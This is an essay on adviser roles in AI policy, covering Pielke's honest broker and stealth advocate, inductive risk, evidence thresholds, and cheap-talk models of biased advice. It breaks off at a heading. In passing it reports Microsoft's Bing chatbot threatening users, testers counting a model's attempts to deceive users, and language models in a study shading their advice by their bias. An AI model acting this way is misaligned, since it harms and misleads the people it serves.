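# Honest Brokers and Issue Advocates: Roles and Credibility in AI Policy Analysis

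## The roles an AI policy analyst can take

AI policy analysts study what governments could do about artificial intelligence and advise the people who decide. They work on questions such as which chips a country should let its companies export, who pays when an AI system causes harm, and what testing a developer must do before releasing a model. Some analysts lay out a legislator's options and let her choose, while others argue for a particular law. A legislator can use both kinds of advice, but she needs to know which kind she is getting, and in AI policy that is not always easy to tell.

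Many analysts entered the field because they fear catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI contributes to mass death, loss of human control or damage of similar scale. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recommends work on US policy as a way to reduce that risk. An analyst who follows this recommendation starts the job with a view about the risk. Her memos may well be fair, but readers have some reason to check them for bias.

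In *Defining Policy Analysis*, Weimer (2021) defines policy analysis, as he did in his textbook with Aidan Vining, as advice to a client that bears on public decisions and takes social values into account. Robert Behn wrote more bluntly in *Policy Analysts, Clients, and Social Scientists* that without a client, you are not doing policy analysis. People in AI policy use the term more loosely, and count a researcher as an analyst even if her only client is whoever in Congress reads her report.

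Many such researchers work at think tanks, organisations outside government that produce policy research and try to get officials to use it. In WashU's *Think Tanks*, Andrew Selee, who heads one, compares them to universities, with scholars who specialise by subject or region, write books and articles, testify before Congress and brief decision-makers. Some think tanks also campaign openly for a political position. Other analysts work at universities, advocacy groups, AI companies, federal agencies and legislative offices, where a single aide may cover a dozen subjects besides AI. As 80,000 Hours points out, most think tanks and advocacy groups have no formal powers. They influence Congress or the White House only if people there trust them.

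Analysts move between research institutes, companies and government. According to the *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, an AI governance institute, seventy-four people took part in its three-month fellowships that year, and alumni of its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. The audience for analysts' work is also growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that US state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills even as federal policy moved toward deregulation, so much of the demand for advice now comes from state legislatures.

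### Pielke's four roles

The most widely used terms for advisers' roles come from *The Honest Broker* (2007), which the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. based largely on his experience with climate policy. Its opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, illustrates the roles with four ways a local might respond to a visitor who asks where to eat. The pure scientist, a researcher who publishes findings and takes no part in how others use them, hands over the government's dietary guidelines and has no interest in the visitor's decision. The science arbiter, who answers decision-makers' factual questions and recommends nothing, behaves like a hotel concierge and answers whatever the visitor asks. The issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. The honest broker describes all the restaurants and lets the visitor pick.

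Pielke distinguishes the issue advocate from the honest broker by their effect on the range of choice. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, his summary of the framework, the advocate wants to reduce the available options, often to one, and the broker wants to clarify or add to them. He compares the broker to a travel website, which lists flights and prices without telling anyone where to go. Issue advocates can be honest too, although the term "honest broker" misleads some readers on this point. Pielke thinks democracy depends on having plenty of advocates.

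Pielke derives the four roles from two questions. The first is how science relates to policy. In what he calls the linear model, experts establish the facts, agreement on the facts leads to political agreement, and action follows. In the stakeholder model, the people who will use research have a say in what researchers study, and everyone accepts that values shape the results. The second question is what experts are for in a democracy. One answer, which Pielke names after James Madison, is that politics is a contest between interest groups in which experts take sides like everybody else. The other, which he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, is that the expert's job is to clarify the alternatives, because the public and its representatives can choose only among those that somebody has made clear to them.

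| | Experts may compete as partisans (Madison) | Experts should clarify options (Schattschneider) |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts first, then policy (linear model)** | Pure scientist | Science arbiter |
| **Research and its use shape each other (stakeholder model)** | Issue advocate | Honest broker |

The pure scientist's place in the partisan column looks odd. She is put there because she adds her findings to a shared pool of knowledge and leaves competing groups to use it as they like.

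The role an analyst should take depends on what people disagree about. Pielke asks readers to imagine fifty people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is coming. They all want to live, so facts about the tornado's path will more or less decide what they do. He then asks readers to imagine the same people deciding whether their community should permit abortion, a question on which no amount of new facts will bring the two sides together. A science arbiter is a great help in the first case but can do much less in the second.

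The reviewer in American Scientist (2008) found this scheme too simple, because questions move from one category to the other as knowledge grows, and experts sometimes serve the public best by narrowing the options. The reviewer's example was Britain's Warnock report of 1984, which set a fourteen-day limit for research on human embryos and so settled a bitter dispute in a way most people could accept. This is a problem for anyone who treats brokering as the best role everywhere, though Pielke does not quite do so. He calls the four roles ideal types, wants all of them filled well, and thinks brokers are unnecessary where rival advocates together already cover the range of options. He also doubts that one person can act as a broker on a heated subject, and recommends committees instead.

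### The stealth issue advocate

Pielke adds a fifth role outside the table, the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. His standard example, which he gave on the Free Mind Podcast's *Roger Pielke Jr. Podcast Transcript* (2023), is the claim that the UN's climate panel says the world must cut emissions by half by 2030. The full claim is that emissions must fall by a certain amount if governments want a given chance of holding warming to 1.5 degrees. Governments negotiated that target, so leaving out the condition makes a political choice sound like a scientific finding. When his host suggested a version that kept the condition and added the scientist's personal reasons for wanting to stop oil, Pielke called it perfectly fine.

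Pielke thinks stealth issue advocacy does the most damage of any role because it harms both policy and science. It harms policy because people who disagree about what they want start arguing over whose studies are sound, and better studies cannot settle that argument. It harms science when the audience notices the hidden advocacy. In *Stealth Issue Advocacy* (2010), Pielke warned that people will then see scientific advice as simply politics and overlook what it does offer. An open advocate who overreaches mostly hurts her own credibility, but a stealth advocate relies on the credibility of the pure scientist and the science arbiter, so people in those roles also come under suspicion, even if they never took a side. In the closing chapter of the 2007 book, Pielke described issue advocacy, often in its stealth form, as a threat to all the other roles, above all the honest broker.

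A political position can be disguised as scientific caution as easily as scientific alarm. Jonathan Adler's "Devaluing Science", a review of Pielke's book in The New Atlantis, agrees with Pielke that opponents of climate treaties often stressed the uncertainty of forecasts when their real objection was to the cost. Adler adds that some laws encourage this, a cause he thinks Pielke missed. Under the US Clean Air Act, a finding that a pollutant endangers health automatically triggers regulation, so everyone with a stake in the regulation has a reason to fight over the finding. A law that attached duties to a scientific finding about an AI model would create the same incentive.

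A person can be a stealth advocate without knowing it. *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement about climate change* describes scientists who do not notice the position implied in their own research or statements. Lackey, who writes about science in environmental policy, attributes the problem to wording. He calls science "normative" when it is developed or presented on the assumption, usually unstated, that a particular policy is the right one, and he thinks the average reader is unlikely to notice that assumption.

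Pielke supports his claim about damage with reasoning and cases, not measurements. On the podcast he treated stealth advocacy as a separate problem from the general fall of trust in institutions, and said that open partisanship also reduces trust in experts among people who do not share their politics. It is also easy to accuse someone of stealth advocacy. In 2010 Pielke accused Jane Lubchenco, then head of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, who had complained of an organised effort to confuse the public about climate and then said that her agency's role was to inform people, not to convince them. Pielke thought she obviously wanted to convince them. Perhaps she did, but an official who corrects errors also wants people to believe the corrections, and wanting that does not by itself mean the official is hiding a policy agenda.

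In AI policy the suspicion more often concerns money. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported for the Washington Examiner that allies of the AI company Anthropic back organisations that warn of the technology's harms. If so, readers can fairly ask about those groups' interests. Pielke's question is instead whether a group argues openly for a policy or presents its preferences as findings, and a group can do either regardless of who funds it.

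### An older typology, and a test of it

Well before Pielke, scholars of policy analysis sorted advisers into types, mainly with government employees in mind. In *Professional roles for policy analysts*, Jenkins-Smith (1982) distinguished objective technicians who stay out of political disputes, advocates who choose their own causes, and advocates who support whatever their employer wants without question. He expected analysts to choose among these roles according to the setting they worked in. Weimer and Vining's textbook calls the same three roles objective technician, issue advocate and client's advocate, and distinguishes them by loyalty. The technician cares most about the integrity of the analysis, the issue advocate about her own idea of a good society, and the client's advocate about her client.

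"Issue advocate" means nearly the same thing in both schemes. Pielke classifies advisers by what they do to the list of options and the older writers classify them by their motives, but both would usually give the label to the same person. The objective technician overlaps considerably with the science arbiter. The client's advocate has no counterpart in Pielke's table, since Pielke wrote for scientists, who seldom see themselves as working for a particular politician.

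The honest broker has no exact counterpart on the older list. Like the technician, she does not push for a particular policy, but she may offer options nobody asked about, whereas the technician analyses the problem she is given. The closest match is a description of the whole profession in *Building Advice*, a review for New Zealand's State Services Commission. In it, Wolf (2000) calls the systematic comparison of alternative policies the hallmark of policy analysis. On that account, analysts of every type learn to do the broker's work, and the types differ in what they do after comparing the options.

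Durning and Osuna (1994), in *Policy analysts' roles and value orientations*, examined whether working analysts fall into such types by studying 38 analysts and researchers in three American states. They used a Q-sort, in which each participant ranks a set of statements by how much they agree with them, and researchers then group participants with similar rankings into types. The study found five types. Wolf names three of them as the objective technician, the client counsellor and the issue advocate, and reports that a repeat of the study in New Zealand also found five types, including those three.

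So the older typology did fairly well, though two of the five types in each country fell outside the shared three. Durning and Osuna also found that their respondents shared many views about roles and values, which suggests that the types differ more in emphasis than in basic beliefs. *The Methodology of Normative Policy Analysis* similarly describes a continuum from a "dispassionate analyst" driven by facts and models to an "advocate–analyst" driven by values. Thirty-eight people are enough to show that a viewpoint exists but not how common it is, and nobody in either study was advising on frontier AI.

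### One question, answered in each role

Suppose a state legislator asks whether developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, should have to undergo outside audits, in which a third-party evaluator tests a company's models or reviews its safety claims. The factual parts of the question are what outsiders find that a company's own testers miss, how long they need, and how many competent evaluators exist. Two legislators who agree on all the facts could still vote differently, because they must also judge how much delay, expense and exposure of trade secrets is worth accepting to reduce a risk whose size nobody knows.

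The pure scientist may have published an experiment in which she planted flaws in several models and counted how many of the flaws auditors found at different levels of access to the models. If the legislator's aide writes to her, she sends the paper and does not write a memo.

The science arbiter does reply, but only to the factual parts of the question. She cannot say whether the state should require audits, but she can say what current tests detect, how often they fail, and how the results change when evaluators can examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. If the aide presses her for a recommendation, she declines and offers to answer another factual question.

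The issue advocate opens her memo by recommending that the legislator require audits before release. She gives her evidence, answers the strongest objections and attaches draft language for a bill. She also explains why she wants audits, for instance because she believes even a small chance of catastrophe outweighs a few months' delay. Another advocate, just as open about his reasons, may urge the legislator to vote no, arguing that audits would burden small developers and reassure the public more than they should.

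Pielke's critics have proposed a variant of this role. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson, 2022) borrows political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of a "thoughtful partisan", who admits to serving some interests over others but tries to help opponents solve a problem together. Dotson's model is a Massachusetts institute that helps firms find affordable substitutes for toxic chemicals. An ordinary regulator would first have to prove the chemicals harmful and then ban them. A thoughtful partisan who favors audits might ask developers which parts of an audit they could accept, then bring the legislator a weaker bill with more votes behind it.

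The client's advocate, the third role in the older typology, would start from what the legislator has already promised her voters and build the best case for it.

The honest broker sends a longer document that lists the state's options. The state could leave the law as it is. It could make developers publish the results of their own tests, or require audits by private evaluators, chosen by either the developer or the state. It could have public employees do the testing. It could also leave testing alone and rely on liability rules or insurance, both of which 80,000 Hours lists as ways to address catastrophic misuse. For each option, the broker gives the likely cost, who would bear it, what the measure would probably catch and what nobody knows yet. She also explains what a legislator would have to care about most to prefer it. She leaves out her own preference, although critics doubt that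 anyone can keep their preferences from shaping such a list.

The stealth advocate wants the same law as the issue advocate, but she gives her memo a title like "What the research shows about AI audits" and writes that the evidence shows independent audits are necessary for safe AI. She leaves out the condition that her conclusion depends on what the legislature wants. If it wants outsiders to check developers' safety claims before release, and will accept the delay, then the evidence favours audits over self-reporting. A stealth opponent can write that the science of auditing is too immature to support a mandate, without saying that he would oppose the mandate however mature the science became.

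Pielke describes stealth advocates as posing as pure scientists or science arbiters, but they can also pose as honest brokers. For example, an analyst who wants a particular bill passed might write a legislator a memo listing three options: doing nothing, a measure that would bankrupt small companies, and the bill she wants. Every sentence in the memo may be true, and the legislator's aide will see what is wrong with it only if he already knows which options she left out.

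## Can an analyst who fears catastrophe be neutral?

Pielke's answer would depend on what officials asked the analyst. In *The Honest Broker* he writes that science plays one role when people share values and face little uncertainty, and another when values are in dispute and uncertainty is high. In the first case, a pure scientist or a science arbiter can supply most of what a decision needs. In the second, according to Dotson's summary, experts have to choose between open advocacy and honest brokering.

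Pielke's example of an approaching tornado meets both conditions, unlike his example of a debate over abortion. David Pannell of the University of Western Australia writes in *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) that on questions like abortion, one side is likely to use whatever facts a scientist offers to defend a position it already holds.

Catastrophic AI risk resembles the tornado in that almost nobody wants mass death, but it fails both of Pielke's conditions. *A Path for Science‑ and Evidence‑based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) lists disagreements about which risks deserve priority, whether and when they will materialise, and who should deal with them. On the facts, some leading AI scientists think the danger is substantial, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it meaningless even to estimate a probability, because no past data exist to check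 the estimate against (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). On values, people who agree about the odds can still disagree about how much present benefit to give up to lower them. Some think talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI does today, a view the philosopher Huw Price criticises in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023).

Experts disagree about whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all, and precautions would burden some people far more than others, so a science arbiter can't settle what a legislator should do by answering factual questions.

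### How the cost of a mistake sets the threshold

The arbiter's own findings may also depend on values, as the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before they accepted that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had framed the question that way.

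Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. The philosopher Heather Douglas revisited it in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. A false positive makes a chemical look more dangerous than it is and leads to overregulation, which industry pays for, while a false negative leads to underregulation, which harms public health. In a given experiment, scientists can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. They could reduce both by using more animals, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

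The same trade-off applies to an analyst deciding whether to warn officials about an AI model. Let *p* be her probability that the danger is real. Let *M* be the cost of a missed danger, meaning the loss a warning would have prevented, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *pM*, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. She should warn when the first is larger, which happens when

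*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a danger is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold for raising the alarm is a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. Two honest analysts who have read the same evidence and both put the probability at 20% could therefore disagree about whether to raise the alarm, because they weigh the errors differently.

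| | Analyst A: a missed danger is nine times as bad | Analyst B: both mistakes are equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected cost of silence** | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| **Expected cost of a warning** | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| **Threshold for warning** | 10% | 50% |
| **What she reports** | "The model is dangerous" | "There is no good case that the model is dangerous" |

A and B disagree only about how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. At a 20% chance of danger, anyone who thinks a missed danger is more than four times as bad should side with A. But an official who reads only the two conclusions will think that A and B disagree about the facts, or that one of them is secretly an advocate.

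The ratio can become enormous when the risk is catastrophic. Price holds that the worse a potential disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For an AI that threatens the whole species, he suggests a rough ceiling on acceptable risk: the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. By the formula above, that threshold suits someone who thinks a missed danger is about ten million times as bad as a false alarm. It isn't clear what in AI would correspond to a single flight, so the number is best read as an illustration. Price concludes that people who dismiss the risk carry a much heavier burden of proof than people who raise it.

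Price considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that his principle would let anybody block anything by describing a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. This is reasonable, but it makes his argument depend on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. His principle is also more convincing about which dangers to investigate than about which technologies to stop. Investigating an imaginary danger wastes some researchers' time, whereas halting a useful technology for no reason could do great harm, which means a larger *F* and therefore a higher threshold.

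### Reporting the probability and leaving the threshold to officials

A and B could avoid their apparent disagreement by both writing "20%" and letting the official decide what to do. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed this approach in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and report probabilities instead. Suppose a scientist has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs more confidence in the batch than a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, she will serve one of them badly. Both can apply the right threshold if she reports the probability that the batch is safe.

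Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, which requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also conceded that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but defends a version of his conclusion for government advisers.

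Rudner's counterargument is correct but less damaging than it seems. The analyst has to decide when to stop studying and publish, and whether to write "20%" or "somewhere between 5% and 40%". Those choices matter, especially to an official whose own threshold is 10%. But the official can ask how she got her estimate and combine it with a different view of the costs, which is much harder to do if she writes only "dangerous".

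Sometimes an analyst may be unable to give a probability. Jeffrey noted that the leading statisticians of his day thought this was often the case. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed the minimax rule, under which people choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Jeffrey thought the rule too pessimistic as a general policy because it treats nature as a malevolent opponent, but he granted that extreme caution is sometimes wise and said that nobody had worked out when. Adler similarly argues in The New Atlantis that research can inform a decision about how cautious to be but cannot by itself justify caution. An analyst who says "nobody knows the odds, so we should prepare for the worst" is recommending a policy.

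Douglas raises a more serious problem for Jeffrey by arguing that scientists make value judgements long before they calculate a probability. For example, regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats. Pathologists examined the same liver slides three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the paper industry's request in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed about how to classify some of the slides and took majority votes. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules. Hiding the rats' doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because the higher doses left liver damage that any pathologist would recognise.

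Somebody who tests AI models has to make similar decisions. Suppose she reads 100 transcripts to see how often a model tried to deceive its user, and finds eight clear cases and twelve borderline ones. She can report any rate from 8% to 20%. If officials see only the final figure, they cannot apply their own values to the borderline cases, because she has already applied hers.

Douglas argues that values can help a scientist decide how much evidence is enough, but can never count as evidence. An analyst who fears catastrophe may therefore issue a warning when she estimates the risk at 10%, even if her colleague would wait for 50%, but she may not raise her estimate from 8% to 20% because she is frightened. With borderline transcripts, though, she could raise it out of fear while sincerely believing that she was only being careful.

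In *The Myth of Objective Scientists* (2011), a review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Pielke discusses an example from a later book by Douglas. An air pollutant is correlated with deaths from respiratory disease, but nobody has shown that it causes them. If controlling the pollutant is cheap, Douglas thinks a scientist may acknowledge the uncertainty and still suggest that the evidence is good enough to blame the pollutant. Pielke objects to even permitting this, because it lets the appeal of a policy decide how scientists interpret the evidence. He wants the scientist to explain what the evidence does and does not prove and leave the rest to politics. He accepts that science cannot be free of values and asks for "value-transparent science", in which scientists may call for action on weak evidence if they say openly that they are doing so.

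Pielke has the better argument about the pollutant. The scientist could write that the link is unproven and that she would act anyway because acting is cheap, and her readers would lose nothing. His advice is harder to follow with the rat livers, because a pathologist makes hundreds of small decisions and may not notice that they lean one way. The AI tester can partly follow it by publishing both figures, 8% and 20%, along with the twelve transcripts.

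### The thoughtful partisan, and other objections to the honest broker

Charles Lindblom thought analysts should stop trying to be neutral. In Dotson's account, Lindblom argued that no expert has the time, information or value-free viewpoint to work out which policy is correct, so every analysis serves some group's interests. His "thoughtful partisan" is an analyst who admits this. Lindblom also believed that much of politics happens through "mutual adjustment", in which rival groups change their positions in response to one another and arrive at results that no central authority planned. Dotson's example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against the CFC gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Before most of the bans took effect, some firms had begun to give up CFCs under public pressure, and Greenpeace had hired engineers to develop a CFC-free refrigerator coolant. By then a ban threatened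 fewer people, and more people were willing to support it.

This role suits an analyst with strong fears better than the broker's does, because she doesn't have to hide them. But it is less suited to preventing the disaster she fears, because, as Dotson admits, mutual adjustment tends to produce small steps. Small steps are acceptable if people can see how each one works before taking another, but someone who expects an irreversible disaster within a few years may think there is no time for this. She might also reasonably doubt that half a safeguard gives half the protection.

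Lindblom's argument applies to the honest broker too, since somebody must choose the options on the broker's list. When the legislator asks about audits of frontier AI, a broker might offer her half a dozen options, from leaving the law alone to having public employees test the models, but omit a ban on training more powerful models because it seems extreme. Analyst A, with her threshold of 10%, would probably include the ban, and B probably wouldn't. Neither can list every policy, so each has to judge which ones deserve the legislator's time, and that judgement depends partly on how bad the analyst thinks each kind of mistake would be. Dotson notes that Pielke's broker still has to put on a show of neutrality among the options.

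Jasanoff (2008), in *Speaking Honestly to Power*, her review of Pielke's book for American Scientist, locates the problem even earlier, in the gathering of information. She argues that scientists take certain values for granted when they choose priorities and methods, and that the public should be able to challenge those choices. She also defends the climate scientists whom Pielke criticised for narrowing the debate by embracing the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions. She replies that a treaty keeps countries talking and can change over time, so supporting it could keep options open. She advises experts to be honest brokers of *scientific* alternatives and to disclose their uncertainty and the limits of their information.

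In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (2008), Bruce Smith called the honest broker a unicorn, saying that nobody in Washington has ever seen one without interests, an agenda or prior values. He pointed out that the UN's climate panel is the kind of broad committee Pielke recommends, yet Pielke accuses it of stealth advocacy. He also asked why Pielke is so suspicious of adversarial argument, which American law and politics rely on everywhere.

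These objections show that nobody can be a perfectly honest broker, but they don't make the role useless. An analyst who adds two options she dislikes to her memo still gives the legislator more to choose from. If A and B write the list together, it will probably include the ban, along with B's reasons against it.

### Should evidence come first?

One way to keep analysts' fears out of policy is to require good evidence of a danger before the government acts on it. Bommasani and sixteen other academics argued for something close to this in a 2024 statement, which Stanford RegLab also published. They warned that major legislation may do more harm than good if lawmakers don't clearly understand the risks it is meant to address, and called for more research on those risks, more transparency from developers and better monitoring of AI systems in use. Where a policy would commit the government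 heavily, they wanted strong evidence of the risk. They also wanted studies of marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible, and a plan setting out in advance which policies would suit which conditions.

There is a good case for this approach. Laws are hard to repeal, and a law aimed at the wrong danger uses up money and political support that a better-aimed law will need. Agreeing on a plan in advance would also make officials choose their thresholds before anyone knows which side the evidence will support.

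Casper and colleagues object that a high standard of evidence is not neutral, because it favours doing nothing. The formula for the threshold supports this objection. An official who refuses to act until she is 90% sure of a danger is behaving as if a false alarm were nine times as bad as a missed danger. She may have good reasons, but she has made a value judgement, just as A did.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is biased. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to release. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the causes. Some harms are hard to measure, and unprecedented ones leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics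 of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and point out that five of the seventeen academics had company ties that the statement did not disclose.

Their solution is to distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding certain uses. Process regulation covers how developers work, for example by making them register their models, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process measures.

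The comparison with tobacco is the weakest part of the paper. The paper's examples are tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and in each case the people raising the alarm were right. A fair test would also include alarms that proved false. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, which shares the worry about corporate influence, notes that AI also differs from tobacco in that some company leaders publicise the dangers of their own products. It adds that they may do this to persuade regulators to rely on them.

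Casper and colleagues are also too quick to assume that process rules do almost no harm. They say the possible harm from requiring developers to register large models is some unnecessary paperwork, which seems about right. But another of their fifteen measures would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, and a company that could lose a lawsuit because of that comparison will change its products as well as its documents.

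Whether a policy is justified when the probability of danger is low depends on how much loss it would prevent as well as on its cost. Suppose a ban would prevent a loss of 9 if the danger were real and cost 1 if it weren't. The ban would then be worth adopting if the probability of danger were above 10%. For a reporting rule that cost a tenth as much and prevented the same loss, the threshold would be about 1%. If the rule prevented only a tenth of the loss, its threshold would be 10% again. The stronger argument for reporting rules is that officials can use them to find out whether they need the ban.

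By 2025 the two sides had moved closer on this point. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in Science with several new co-authors, argues that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to speed up the search for evidence. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* says that "striking divides" among AI experts will make consensus difficult, but that governments can create the conditions for a serious attempt to reach it.

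Analysts A and B could both support rules of that kind. The results might lower their estimates to 5% or raise them to 60%, and in either case the two would agree on what to advise. If their estimates stayed at 20%, they would still disagree about a ban, and the legislator would have to decide which mistake she would rather risk.

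## Why officials believe or discount advice from a committed source

Analysts A and B read the same evidence and agreed on the odds, but they wanted different things done. An official who hears from only one of them has to work out how much of her advice reflects the evidence and how much reflects her view of which mistake is worse. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s, using mathematical models in which an adviser has information the official needs and cares what he does with it.

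### How much information survives a difference in aims

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an adviser can credibly tell an official when the two want different things. The simple version that textbooks usually teach can be applied to how strictly a state should regulate frontier AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. The adviser knows which level the official would pick if he had her knowledge. She wants a level higher than that by a fixed amount, called her bias, which he knows. She faces no direct penalty for anything she says, and he can't check it, so economists call her advice cheap talk.

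An adviser who wants a higher level than the official does can't credibly give him an exact number. If he believed her, she would add her bias to the true figure, and if he subtracted the bias, she would add it twice. A vaguer message can be credible. On a scale from 0 to 1, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 can tell him whether the right level is below or above 0.3, and he then picks the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. Suppose the right level is 0.2, so that she would like 0.3. She truthfully says "low", because saying "high" would lead him to choose 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is.

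| Adviser's bias | What she can credibly say | Official's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | The exact level | 0 |
| **0.05** | Below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 | 0.016 |
| **0.1** | Below 0.3 or above 0.3 | 0.031 |
| **0.25 or more** | Nothing he should act on | 0.083 |

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) restates the general rule that each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Three messages therefore fit on the scale only if the bias is under 1/12, and two only if it is under 1/4.

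The ranges are narrowest at the bottom of the scale, so an analyst who is known to favour strict rules gives more precise information when she says that light rules are enough. Her bias also hurts her, because the official corrects for it. On average she gets no stricter rules than an unbiased adviser would, and his decisions fit the facts less well, which she also dislikes. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that the adviser and the official both prefer the more informative outcome in this version.

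Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Truthful AI Advisors* that people in laboratory versions of the game reveal less as their aims diverge from the listener's, but often more than the theory predicts. They also gave the adviser's part to eight language models, which mostly reported the true number plus their bias. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number.

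The model also doesn't apply when an adviser offers evidence that the official can check, or talks about something in which she has no stake. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The buyer has no reason to believe the seller if she says both goods are excellent. But she earns the same from either, so the buyer can believe her about which is better, and her chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, an advocate who wants a legislature to pass an AI safety bill, and doesn't mind which, is credible when she compares two drafts.

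Jain and Roy point out that the gap between what an adviser wants and what an official wants can change with the news. Their example is a spending agency that wants a bigger budget than the treasury does, especially when the economy is doing well. A good economic forecast then makes the agency's account of its needs less credible. By the same reasoning, an alarming public report about an AI model could make a safety advocate less credible on the details if it raised the level of regulation she wanted by more than it raised the official's.

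The model fits AI policy badly in two respects. In the model, the adviser knows the right answer, which nobody does about catastrophic risk. Every disagreement in the model also comes from a difference in aims, whereas an analyst may want stricter rules than the official because she puts the probability of disaster at 20% and he puts it at 2%. If he attributes the whole gap to bias and corrects for it, he may discard what she has learned.

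### When biased advice is worth having

Officials often face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to back a bill. Suppose an official thinks a bill is equally likely to be good or bad and will back it only if he is more than 70% confident that it is good. A neutral adviser judges bills correctly 80% of the time. A known advocate endorses every good bill, but also 60% of the bad ones. The table shows how many of 100 good bills and 100 bad ones each would endorse, and how confident the official should be that a bill is good after hearing from each of them.

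| Adviser | Good bills endorsed | Bad bills endorsed | Confidence after endorsement | Confidence after opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| **Known advocate** | 100 | 60 | 62.5% | 0% |
| **Equally likely to be either** | 90 | 40 | 69% | 14% |

The neutral adviser's endorsement persuades the official, but the advocate's doesn't, because 60 of her 160 endorsements go to bad bills. When she opposes a bill, however, he can be certain it is bad, because she never opposes a good one.

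This official wasn't going to back the bill without advice, so the advocate's opposition doesn't change his decision. It matters much more to a colleague who likes the bill and will back it unless his confidence in it falls below 15%. The neutral adviser can't change his mind, because even her opposition leaves his confidence at 20%. He drops the bill if the advocate opposes it. Even if she mistakenly opposed 5% of good bills, her opposition would still lower his confidence to 11%.

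In 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision-maker may do best to consult a source that shares his leanings, even if biased advice is no easier to obtain than neutral advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied this argument to foreign policy, where mistakes can have serious consequences for leaders and an unexpected "no" from a biased adviser is a warning that a neutral one could not give. A legislator who already favours AI regulation might therefore learn most from a safety group that tells her a particular safety bill is bad.

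This works only if the biased adviser sometimes says no. An advocate who endorsed every bill would leave both officials at 50%. The official's leanings may also affect what information reaches him. *The Politics of Biased Information* describes a 2009 model in which policymakers' bias leads to the same bias in the information they receive.

### How suspicion spoils neutral advice

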